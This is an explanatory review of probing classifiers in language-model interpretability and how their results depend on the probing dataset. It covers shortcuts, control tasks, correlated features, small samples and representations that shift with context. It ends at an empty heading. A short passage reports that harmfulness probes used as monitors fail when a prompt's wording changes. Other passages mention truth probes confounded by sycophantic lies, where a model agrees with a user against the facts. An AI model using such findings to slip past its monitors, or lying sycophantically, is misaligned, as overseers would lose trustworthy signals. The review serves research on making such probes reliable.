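# Limits of probing classifiers: dependence on the probing dataset and the loss of detail about individual examples

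## What does a probing experiment measure?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to test whether those numbers carry information about some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement. The network, called the probed model, keeps the same weights while the probe trains. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training set, researchers usually conclude that the network has encoded the property.

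Probing developed in research on language. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces it to two studies from 2015, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues. Both trained classifiers on static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. A year later, Xing Shi and colleagues probed the hidden states of a translation network, and Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method for image models. Older translation systems had explicit grammatical components, but a neural one has no identifiable ones, so researchers needed an indirect test to find out how much grammar it had learned. Probes are now "among the most widely used tools" for analysing what networks represent, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues.

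### A part-of-speech probe on BERT

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, ran seventeen kinds of probing task on six language models. In one very simple experiment, they read parts of speech from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *BERT* (2018) describes how the model's developers hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text at random and trained the model to guess them. The training text contained about 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. It didn't label nouns, so we can't assume that BERT represents them.

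The experimenter first needs labels, which here come from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. For example, "book" is labeled as a verb in "she will book a room" and as a noun in "she read the book". Liu and colleagues used the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, and the English Web Treebank, which consists of online writing such as reviews and emails. The sentences and their labels together form the probing dataset.

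Next the experimenter runs each sentence through the frozen model. The version of BERT in this example has twelve layers, applied in sequence. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of 768 numbers) per token and computes a new one, mixing in information from the other tokens in the sentence. This new vector is the token's activation at that layer. The experimenter picks a layer, say the sixth, and stores its activations. When BERT split a word into pieces, Liu and colleagues kept the vector of the last piece. The probe is given only the resulting table, in which each row holds a word's 768 numbers and its label but not the word itself.

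Then comes the training. A linear classifier holds one list of weights w_t and one constant b_t for every possible tag t. Given an activation h, it computes a score for each tag,

score(t) = w_t · h + b_t,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The tag with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labelled examples as well as they can. For a yes-or-no property a single list of weights is enough, and researchers often read that list as the direction in which the model encodes the property; hence the name probe direction. Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe on purpose, because a weak classifier can pick up only what is easy to extract.

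Last, the experimenter tests the probe on held-out words, which were not used to train it. At layer 6, the probe tagged 95.15% of words correctly on the English Web Treebank and 96.95% on the Penn Treebank.

Those numbers are less striking next to their baselines. A linear probe on GloVe, a set of static word vectors, already reached 83.93% and 90.49%. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a classifier can usually predict it from the word alone. A probe on layer 0 of BERT, the input vectors before the first of the twelve layers, reached 86.77% and 89.99%. The gain of seven or eight points from layer 0 to layer 6 is more interesting, since it suggests how much BERT's processing of context adds.

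### Four things the score depends on

Belinkov's review gives the parts of such an experiment a notation, which makes it easier to see how much goes into the final number.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | The probed model | BERT |
| D_O | The original dataset, on which f was trained | Books and English Wikipedia |
| g | The probe, which maps the activations f_l(x) at layer l to a predicted property | A linear classifier on layer 6 |
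| D_P | The probing dataset, pairs of inputs x and labels z | A treebank |
| PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) | The score of the probe | 95.15% accuracy |

The score depends on all four arguments, but people tend to quote it as a fact about f alone ("BERT knows parts of speech"), which leaves out the other three.

The four are hard to separate. On the English Web Treebank, the best layer of BERT scored 95.21% and the best layer of an early OpenAI language model scored 91.28%. The models differ in design, since BERT processes text in both directions and the OpenAI model only from left to right. But BERT was also trained on about four times as much text, and the OpenAI model's training text was in lower case. Because both f and D_O changed, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. Belinkov points out that this is normal, since published models rarely have the same training data.

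The probing dataset also affects whether BERT's layer 0 appears to carry more part-of-speech information than GloVe. Layer 0 scores almost three points higher than GloVe on the English Web Treebank but half a point lower on the Penn Treebank, with the same two models and the same kind of probe. The half-point difference may be noise, and the treebanks differ in their annotation as well as their text.

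### The score as an average

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe gets right. With N test examples,

accuracy = (1/N) × (number of i for which g(f_l(x_i)) = z_i).

Each example adds one to the count if the probe labels it correctly and zero if it doesn't, and dividing the count by N gives the mean. An accuracy of 95.15% means that the probe mislabels about one word in twenty, but readers can't tell from this figure which words those are or whether they have anything in common.

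Some words are much harder to tag than others. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained 26 part-of-speech probes, one for each of 13 layers in a Dutch version of BERT and in a multilingual one. All 26 probes gave the correct tag on 85% of the test data, so every difference in accuracy between layers and models comes from the remaining 15%.

For yes-or-no properties, many studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. A probe for such a property gives each example a score, and computing accuracy requires choosing a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, three positives with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives with scores 0.5 and 0.1 form six pairs. The positive has the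 higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means that the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. AUROC is also an average, taken over pairs of examples.

### What researchers infer from high and low scores

Belinkov found that researchers had taken a high probing score as a sign that the representation is of good quality, that the information in it is readable, or that a classifier can extract that information. They often left these terms undefined. They took a low score to mean that the property is absent, or present in a form that the model could not use. Some also treated a high score as evidence of how the model performs its original task.

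A property is *encoded* if a classifier can read it from the activations, and *used* if changing it there changes the model's output. A probing experiment, as described so far, tests only whether a property is encoded. The experimenter trains the probe after the model is finished and does not check whether later layers draw on what the probe found. Barez and colleagues mention information "left over" from earlier processing as one way a property can be encoded without being used. They advise treating probing as a source of hypotheses, which other methods then test by intervening on the activations.

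A low score is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues note that either the information is missing or the probe is too weak to extract it. In their tests on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, a linear probe for grammatical errors scored 29.37 out of 100. A small neural network scored 47.45 on activations from the same model, so the linear probe's score alone would have understated what ELMo's activations contain.

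### Control tasks

A stronger probe may learn the task itself, and the experimenter may then wrongly credit the model. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which would not show that the camera had learned to recognise them. Similarly, if the activations preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough labels can learn any task that it could have learned from the sentence itself.

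The best-known check comes from the paper behind that post. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe a second time, on labels that no model could have learned beforehand. They took every distinct word in the vocabulary, drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags for it at random, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Book" might become an adjective wherever it appears. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which word goes with which tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

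selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, with the Penn Treebank as the probing dataset, reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's extra 0.1 points on real tags are weak evidence about ELMo, because that probe was also much better at memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

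Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may rely on word identity, which may be easier to read from the first layer. This would leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

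Researchers have also questioned control tasks themselves. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt to the model instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper argues that random labels do not guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences.

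Researchers have nonetheless kept using and adapting control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted by a technique called patching. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity, computed here as a difference in AUROC, stayed positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on. This is good evidence against the explanation that the probes detect only position, but experimenters can only control for explanations they have thought of.

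Neither version solves the two problems discussed in the rest of this report. The control task uses the same sentences as the real task, so a quirk of those sentences affects both. If nearly every capitalised word in a treebank is a proper noun, for example, a probe could find proper nouns by detecting capital letters. Its selectivity would be high, because capital letters don't help predict the control task's random tags, but it would still fail on text typed in lower case. Selectivity is also the difference between two averages, so, like accuracy, it doesn't show how the probe performs on individual words.

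### Two limits

The first limit is that a probing result depends on the probing dataset. Training or testing the probe on other examples of the same property may change the score, and with it the conclusion about the model. Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset, including its size and composition, was "not well studied", and asked for more careful work. Current advice from Barez and colleagues includes reporting whether a finding is stable across random seeds and data splits. This is worth doing because it can reveal that a result depended on a lucky split, but every split draws on the same pool of sentences, so the check can't show whether the finding would hold on a different kind of text.

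The second limit is the loss of detail about individual examples. A population-level result, such as mean accuracy, describes a whole set of examples. An instance-level result is a claim about one input, for instance that BERT represents "flies" as a verb in "time flies like an arrow". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction between global explanations, which concern how a model works overall, and local ones, which concern its prediction for a specific input. It classes probing as global.

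A probe returns a prediction for every word, so it is easy to treat a result about the whole dataset as a result about individual words. Hewitt and Liang trained two probes on ELMo whose accuracies differed by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the probes made different mistakes. The linear probe tended to label adjectives as nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". The larger probe tended to label names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Both probes used the same activations. If one of them mislabels "Systems", the cause may be what ELMo encodes about that word or where that probe drew its boundary, and an accuracy of 97% doesn't show which.

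## Why does the result change when the examples change?

A probe trained on different examples can learn different weights, and even the same weights can score differently on a new test set. The probe may rely on a shortcut, or its training set may have been too small. The new data may have a different mix of easy and hard examples, or different correlations between features. The model may also encode the property differently in the new context. Several of these causes can contribute to the same drop in accuracy.

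### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but isn't the property the researcher wants to detect. Suppose researchers probe a model for sarcasm with dataset A, in which half the sentences are sarcastic. Most of the sarcastic sentences happen to end in an exclamation mark, and the presence or absence of that mark matches the label in 95% of the examples. A probe that detected sarcasm itself from the activations would be right in only 85%.

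| | Dataset A | Exclamation marks independent of the label | Exclamation marks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the shortcut | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Probe that reads the property | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The better probe scores ten points lower than the worse one on dataset A, so training on A favours the worse probe. Testing on held-out examples from A doesn't reveal the problem, because the exclamation marks appear in those examples too.

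A probe could also combine the two signals, but this may not change its predictions. The odds that the exclamation mark is right are 19 to 1, while the odds for the sarcasm signal are less than 6 to 1. If both are yes-or-no signals that make their mistakes independently, the best combination follows the exclamation mark whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same predictions as the shortcut. Activations carry graded signals, so a real probe will often fall somewhere between relying only on the exclamation mark and relying only on the sarcasm signal.

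The source of a text can also be a shortcut. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) studies Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. Its creators gathered its two parts differently. The large part has 1.6 million tweets that contained emoticons. A program labelled each tweet by its emoticon, then deleted the emoticon. The small part has 359 tweets about chosen subjects, labelled by hand.

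Vargas and colleagues took 200 tweets from each part, balanced for sentiment. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, to tell which part a tweet came from. The probe was right 91.4% of the time on 319 other tweets. It was still right 86.9% of the time when random numbers replaced GPT-2's trained weights.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so the clues to a tweet's source must be close to the surface of the text. Sentiment is much harder to detect from random features. A sentiment probe on random GPT-2 features reached only 57.8% on the hand-labelled tweets.

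Combining examples from several sources is harmless if every source supplies both classes in equal proportion. But if most positive examples come from one source and most negative ones from another, a probe can score well by recognising the source. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a software library for this problem and calls a later change in the link between source and label "provenance shift".

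Probes for harmful requests may learn to recognise where a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on several language models, following earlier work. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one collection of ordinary prompts, so a prompt's source determined its label. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. They recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts not used in training.

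These low scores don't yet prove that the probes used a shortcut. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so a probe would also score near zero if all the new activations fell on the harmless side of its threshold, even if it still ranked harmful prompts above ordinary ones.

The follow-up experiments are better evidence. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased some of the harmless prompts to remove the typical wording of a harmful request, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The wording clearly mattered a lot, but content seems to have had some effect too, since the probes flagged nearly all of the original prompts and a smaller share of the altered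 ones.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using activations, also scored above 95% on most pairs of collections. The probes could therefore have relied on similar word patterns, but this result doesn't show that they did.

### The mix of easy and hard examples

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each group of examples:

accuracy = Σ (share of group k) × (accuracy on group k).

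Suppose a test set has 900 common examples, which a probe labels with 97% accuracy, and 100 rare ones, which it labels with 27% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. With equal numbers of common and rare examples, the same probe on the same model would have an accuracy of 0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 27% = 62%.

One of the harmfulness probes that Wang and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, correctly labelled 86% of the ordinary prompts in the Dolly collection and 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The same probe would therefore be 80.3% accurate on a test set with nine Dolly prompts for every HarmBench prompt, but 57.5% accurate on an even split.

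AUROC removes part of the problem because it doesn't depend on how many positives and negatives there are. But it still depends on the mix of examples within each class, so adding easy positives raises it.

Changing the dataset can also make a probe look better. Vargas and colleagues trained a sentiment probe on the automatically labelled tweets. It scored 76.4% on held-out tweets from the same source and 78.7% on the hand-labelled ones. One likely reason is that emoticons make poor labels. For example, "Just another SARS is coming..." is labelled positive because its author added a smiley, so a probe that detected sentiment perfectly would be marked wrong on it.

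The mix of examples also affects training, which minimises the total error. A rare group contributes little to that total, so if common and rare examples need different weights, the probe will mostly fit the common ones.

### Correlated features

A probe's weights depend on how features vary together, even when the average difference between positive and negative examples stays the same. This is easiest to see in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for fitting a linear classifier. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give its formula as

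w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ∝ means that only the direction of w matters, not its length.

For example, a probe might use two features, each with a variance of 1. On average, positive examples are higher than negative ones by 1 on the first feature and by 0.5 on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0.5). If the features are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves this difference unchanged, so the probe direction is also (1, 0.5).

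Now let the correlation be 0.8. The inverse has 1/0.36 on its diagonal and −0.8/0.36 off it, which gives

- first weight: (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.36 = 0.6 / 0.36
- second weight: (0.5 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.36 = −0.3 / 0.36

The direction is therefore (2, −1). Its cosine with the old direction is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

The second weight is now negative, although positive examples still have higher values on the second feature. This is because the second feature now helps cancel noise in the first. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the first feature is a signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so both features get equally large weights, though the second contains no signal.

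Statisticians use the term "suppressor variable" for a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by correcting another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good prediction still has to correct for age.

In the two-feature example, both probes do equally well on their own data, with an AUROC of 0.79 if the features are normally distributed within each class. But the probe trained on the correlated data falls to 0.68 on the uncorrelated data, and the other probe falls to 0.73 on the correlated data. A probe's score on its original dataset does not show that its performance will drop on the other.

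The same thing can happen with logistic regression, which most researchers use instead of LDA to fit probes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) considers a model that represents truth along one direction and another feature along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it. Logistic regression then tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature. Using the difference between the class means as the probe direction avoids this tilt, but the probe still picks up any feature correlated with the label, including a shortcut.

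A probe direction can classify examples well without being the direction along which the model represents the property. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best direction for classification was not the best for steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the model's output). Directions closer to the mean difference worked better for steering.

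### Too few examples

An activation often has more dimensions than the probing dataset has examples, and then the data can't determine a single direction. Suppose that there are 500 examples with 768 numbers each. A direction v that gives zero on every training activation has to satisfy 500 equations,

v · hᵢ = 0 for i = 1, ..., 500,

in 768 unknowns. This leaves at least 268 dimensions of solutions. Adding any of them to the probe's weights changes none of its training scores, because (w + v) · hᵢ = w · hᵢ. On a new example, v · h is usually not zero, so two probes that agree on all the training data can disagree elsewhere. The training procedure chooses between them by some other rule, such as a preference for small weights.

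If the 500 activations are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the model encodes anything.

In LDA, the same shortage of data means that Σ has no inverse, so Sadeghi and Becker add a constant λ to its diagonal. A larger λ brings the probe direction closer to the mean difference and corrects less for correlations, so the direction depends partly on a value the researcher chooses.

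Having more examples than dimensions helps, but it isn't always enough. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analysed probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. They described the activations by directions that are uncorrelated with one another in the training data. A probe without regularization (a penalty on large weights) then gives each direction the weight

w = (covariance with the target) / (variance along the direction).

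A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. With n examples, the typical size of the resulting weight is σ_f / (σ_v √n), where σ_f and σ_v are the standard deviations of the target and of the activations along that direction. The weight is therefore larger for directions along which the activations vary less.

For example, with 2,500 training examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 2. A direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a real correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of only 0.5. The error hardly matters on the training data, where the irrelevant direction moves predictions by about 0.02. But on a dataset where both directions have a standard deviation of 1, the irrelevant direction would move predictions by about 2 and the relevant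 one by only 0.5. Regularization limits this error by adding λ/n to the variance in the denominator of the weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested their account on Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. Each activation had 4,096 numbers. The unregularized probe fitted the years best. They then replaced the activation's value along the probe direction with its value for another person, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from that person's. The error was 13.7 with the unregularized probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a regularized one.

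The researchers fitted and evaluated the probes on the same data, so the unregularized probe's better fit is partly overfitting. But chance can't fully explain the failure, because they also found it in a small model for which they had every possible input up to a certain length.

When the test set is small, the result can also change by chance. With 100 test examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the ranking of two probes can easily reverse. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared BERT with GloVe on recognising whether a sentence is in the past or present tense. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect the difference reliably, but 4,096 were enough.

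They also proposed a formula for how much training data such a comparison needs. For this comparison, the formula gave between about 158,000 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the size of the pilot dataset, although about 16,000 were enough in practice. The formula seems too cautious to be a useful guide to the minimum.

Some probes need very few examples of one class. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results when negative examples are abundant. However, one of its tasks was spam detection, and according to the paper, spam is a simple concept for modern language models.

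### A different encoding in a different context

The causes above can all change the result even if the model represents the property the same way in every example. But the model's representation may also change with the context.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this in Google's Gemma 3 models. They paired yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and trained a probe to tell factual answers from false ones, with no earlier conversation in the prompt. They then placed each question after a short conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. On held-out questions, the same probe scored false answers above factual ones.

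The probe could still be using a shortcut. In ordinary conversations, the factual answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give, and the probe may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary conversations and opposite day, so that it had to work in both contexts.

The researchers tested the new probe during longer conversations, including one in which the model plays a spiritual guide who talks about chakras. It still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%.

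These results make a simple shortcut less likely, but they don't exclude a subtler one, such as whether an answer fits the role the model is playing. The experiments also covered few conversations. The reversal was much weaker after stories that were clearly fiction, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, changed little.

### Two readings of a failed transfer

A probe can work on dataset A and fail on dataset B for two main reasons. The model may encode the property the same way in both datasets, but the probe learned a shortcut or some other poor direction from A. Or the model may have no single encoding of the property, and the probe may have found a real encoding that applies only to A.

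Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, criticise earlier work for treating a truth probe's failure to transfer to other datasets as evidence against a general encoding of truth. A general direction may exist even if training on one dataset doesn't find it. They add that successful transfer doesn't rule out other directions that work only in one domain.

A first test is to train a new probe on dataset B. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, using probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The original probes transferred poorly, but linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still do well. The information was therefore still in the activations, but its relation to correctness appeared to have changed. This result doesn't decide between the two readings,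 since each dataset could have its own shortcut.

Researchers can test for a shortcut by changing one suspected feature at a time while keeping the property the same. If accuracy falls sharply when only the wording changes, the probe depended on the wording. Some probes pass such tests. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. The probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models tested when any one of the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. With two changes at once, it did so on five of the six.

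Another test is to train one probe on A and B together. If no linear probe classifies both well, a single linear encoding is unlikely. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so one direction works for all of them.

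But this doesn't prove that the model uses one encoding. If it represented the property along one direction in A and another in B, the sum of the two directions might work on both. Testing the joint probe on a third dataset not used in training would help, because a general direction should work there too, while a sum of two dataset-specific directions may not.

Researchers can also erase the information that a linear probe uses in A and then train a new probe on B. If the new probe fails, the two datasets shared the erased information. If it works as well as before, B contains other information that a probe can use. Ying and colleagues got mixed results when they erased the information for one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data but transferred to only some kinds.

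Comparing the probe directions themselves is less decisive than it looks. The ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally, including the many along which activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the dimensions by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)).

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It is therefore a good measure of whether two probes agree, but it doesn't show which of the two reasons explains a disagreement.

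Finally, researchers can intervene on the activations along the probe direction in contexts A and B and compare the effects on the model's output. If the intervention affects the relevant answers in A but not in B, the model probably uses different directions in the two contexts. If it affects them in neither, the probe may have found something that the model doesn't use. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. This suggests that the meaning of a direction can depend on the context, which a shortcut in the probing dataset would not explain. It doesn't show that the probed representations caused the change, because the researchers intervened before the model answered, whereas their probes read the activations at the answer itself.

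## How far do results on grammar and word classes depend on the dataset?

Early probing work mostly studied grammar, and much of the evidence on how results vary with the dataset comes from it. Most of these experiments used BERT and other models from 2018 to 2020. A part-of-speech probe on BERT loses little accuracy when the test sentences are longer than the training sentences or cover another topic. It is much less accurate on words absent from the training data and on words whose tag differs from their usual one.

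### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Most words in a treebank are easy to tag, so a probe can score well on an ordinary test set without handling the hard ones. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, a setup they call extrapolation. They reasoned that if a probe reads abstract grammatical information from the activations, what it learns from easy examples should also work on hard ones.

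One study probed every layer of BERT-base using two samples of 1,000 sentences from the English Web Treebank, one for training and one for testing. The probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and its two tasks were part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe receives the activations of two words, one of which depends grammatically on the other, and predicts their relation. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" is the subject of "barked". On ordinary test sets, probes usually exceed 95% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and can exceed 90% on dependency labelling.

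A low score on hard examples could just mean that they are hard for any probe. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore trained a control probe on all the training examples, easy and hard, and tested it on the same hard examples. The gap between the two probes' scores shows how much accuracy the first probe lost by training only on easy examples. The easy sets were also smaller, but this explains little of the gap, since randomly halving the ordinary training set lowered accuracy by at most 1%.

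They tried six definitions of "hard".

| Criterion | Easy examples | Hard examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Words in short sentences | Words in long sentences | Part-of-speech accuracy mostly 1–2 points below the control |
| Arc length (dependency labelling only) | Related words next to each other | Related words more than four positions apart | At most 46%, against up to 85% for the control |
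| Most frequent tag (part of speech only) | Words with their usual tag | Words with another tag | 23–42 points below an ordinary test |
| Tag proportions (part of speech only) | Words with a tag that is common for them | Words with a tag that is rare for them, and new words | Smaller gap to the control than with the most frequent tag |
| Speed of learning | Examples that probes learn early in training | Examples that probes learn late | Largest gap to the control |
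| Loss | Examples on which trained probes make small errors | Examples on which they make large errors | Lowest scores for the control |

Sentence length made the least difference. In one version, easy sentences had fewer than 17 words and hard ones more than 29, with the cutoffs based on readability research. The part-of-speech probe was never more than 3 points below its control. Dependency labelling suffered more, scoring up to 8 points lower than on the ordinary test. The small effect on tagging makes sense because a long sentence still contains many easy words.

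Arc length, the distance between the two related words, mattered much more. A probe trained only on pairs of adjacent words labelled at most 46% of the long-distance relations correctly at any layer. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training set raised the maximum to 62%, still far below the control's 85%. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that this split gives no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge.

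This conclusion may be too strong, because some relations rarely hold between adjacent words. In "she left because the rain had stopped", the verb "stopped" depends on "left", and other words normally separate the two verbs in sentences like this. A probe that has seen few examples of a label will do badly on it, whatever BERT encodes. A fairer test would compare accuracy only on relations that are common at both distances.

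The split by most frequent tag is easier to interpret. If "book" is usually a noun in the training sample, the probe is trained on it only as a noun and then tested on it as a verb. Every word in the easy set has a single tag, so a probe can fit that set perfectly by memorising words, and the memorised tag is wrong for every hard example. The probes scored lowest on BERT's early layers and did much better on later ones. This suggests that they relied heavily on word identity in the early layers, while the later layers contained information that also worked for unusual uses.

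### The best layer can change too

Researchers often use probes to find which layer of a model represents a property most clearly. In BERT, probe accuracy for grammar usually peaks in the middle layers, but this peak disappeared under the speed-of-learning split.

To measure how quickly a probe learns each example, Kunz and Kuhlmann trained ten probes on the full training set and checked their predictions at seven points early in training. An example counted as easy if most of these 70 predictions were correct. A new probe trained only on the easy examples did very badly on the others, and its accuracy kept falling towards the higher layers. The easy set probably left out whole patterns that the probe needed. The "hard" examples weren't especially difficult in themselves, since the control probe did about as well on them as on an ordinary test set.

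The split by loss also changed the ranking of layers. Part-of-speech accuracy fell sharply at layers 6 to 8, which were the best in the other two setups. But this split is partly circular, because it selects examples on which similar probes had already done badly.

Both results show that a ranking of layers can depend on which examples the probe trains on. Neither is good evidence that the middle layers of BERT lack grammatical information. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly note that when a probe fails to extrapolate, the information may be present, but the probe may have learned to use something else. They still consider false positives the greater danger, since ordinary probing tends to overestimate what a representation contains.

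### Neighbouring words

A probe receives the activation of one word at a time, but BERT has already mixed information from the other words into that activation, so the probe may be able to work out the grammar of the sentence by itself. *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2020) tests how much of the surrounding text a probe can recover.

The probes were trained on 43,124 examples to identify the word one, two or three positions to the left or right of a given word. There were 8,282 possible answers, so guessing would almost never succeed.

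| Word to identify | Best accuracy on BERT | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two positions away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three positions away | 14.7% | 5 |

At layer 0, which has no information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy was only 6% to 12%. It was above zero because some words often occur together.

Neighbouring words can reveal a word's part of speech. In "the run was long", for example, "run" stands between "the" and "was", so it is almost certainly a noun. A probe could learn such combinations from the treebank even if BERT had no general representation of nouns. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers should rule this out before concluding that a model encodes grammar.

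The usual baselines can't show whether a probe relies on grammar or just on information about neighbouring words. Neighbouring words don't help to predict the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so a probe that relied on them would still have high selectivity. Comparing BERT with its layer 0 doesn't help either, because layer 0 lacks information about both neighbouring words and grammar. A network with random weights does combine information from neighbouring words, but it may preserve that information in a less usable form than a trained network does.

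The hypothesis could also explain why different layers suit different tasks. A word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and its immediate neighbours, which are easiest to recover from the lower layers. Relations between words depend on a wider context, and words two or three positions away are easiest to recover from the middle layers. The ranking of layers might therefore reflect where BERT stores information about nearby words, rather than a sequence of grammatical processing steps.

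However, the experiment shows only that the neighbouring words are available, and other probes may not use them. Using context also can't be sharply separated from knowing grammar, since people rely on the same neighbours to recognise "run" as a noun. The probe's results depend on the dataset if it learned a list of word combinations rather than a general category, because its accuracy would then fall on texts with other combinations.

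### Memorised words

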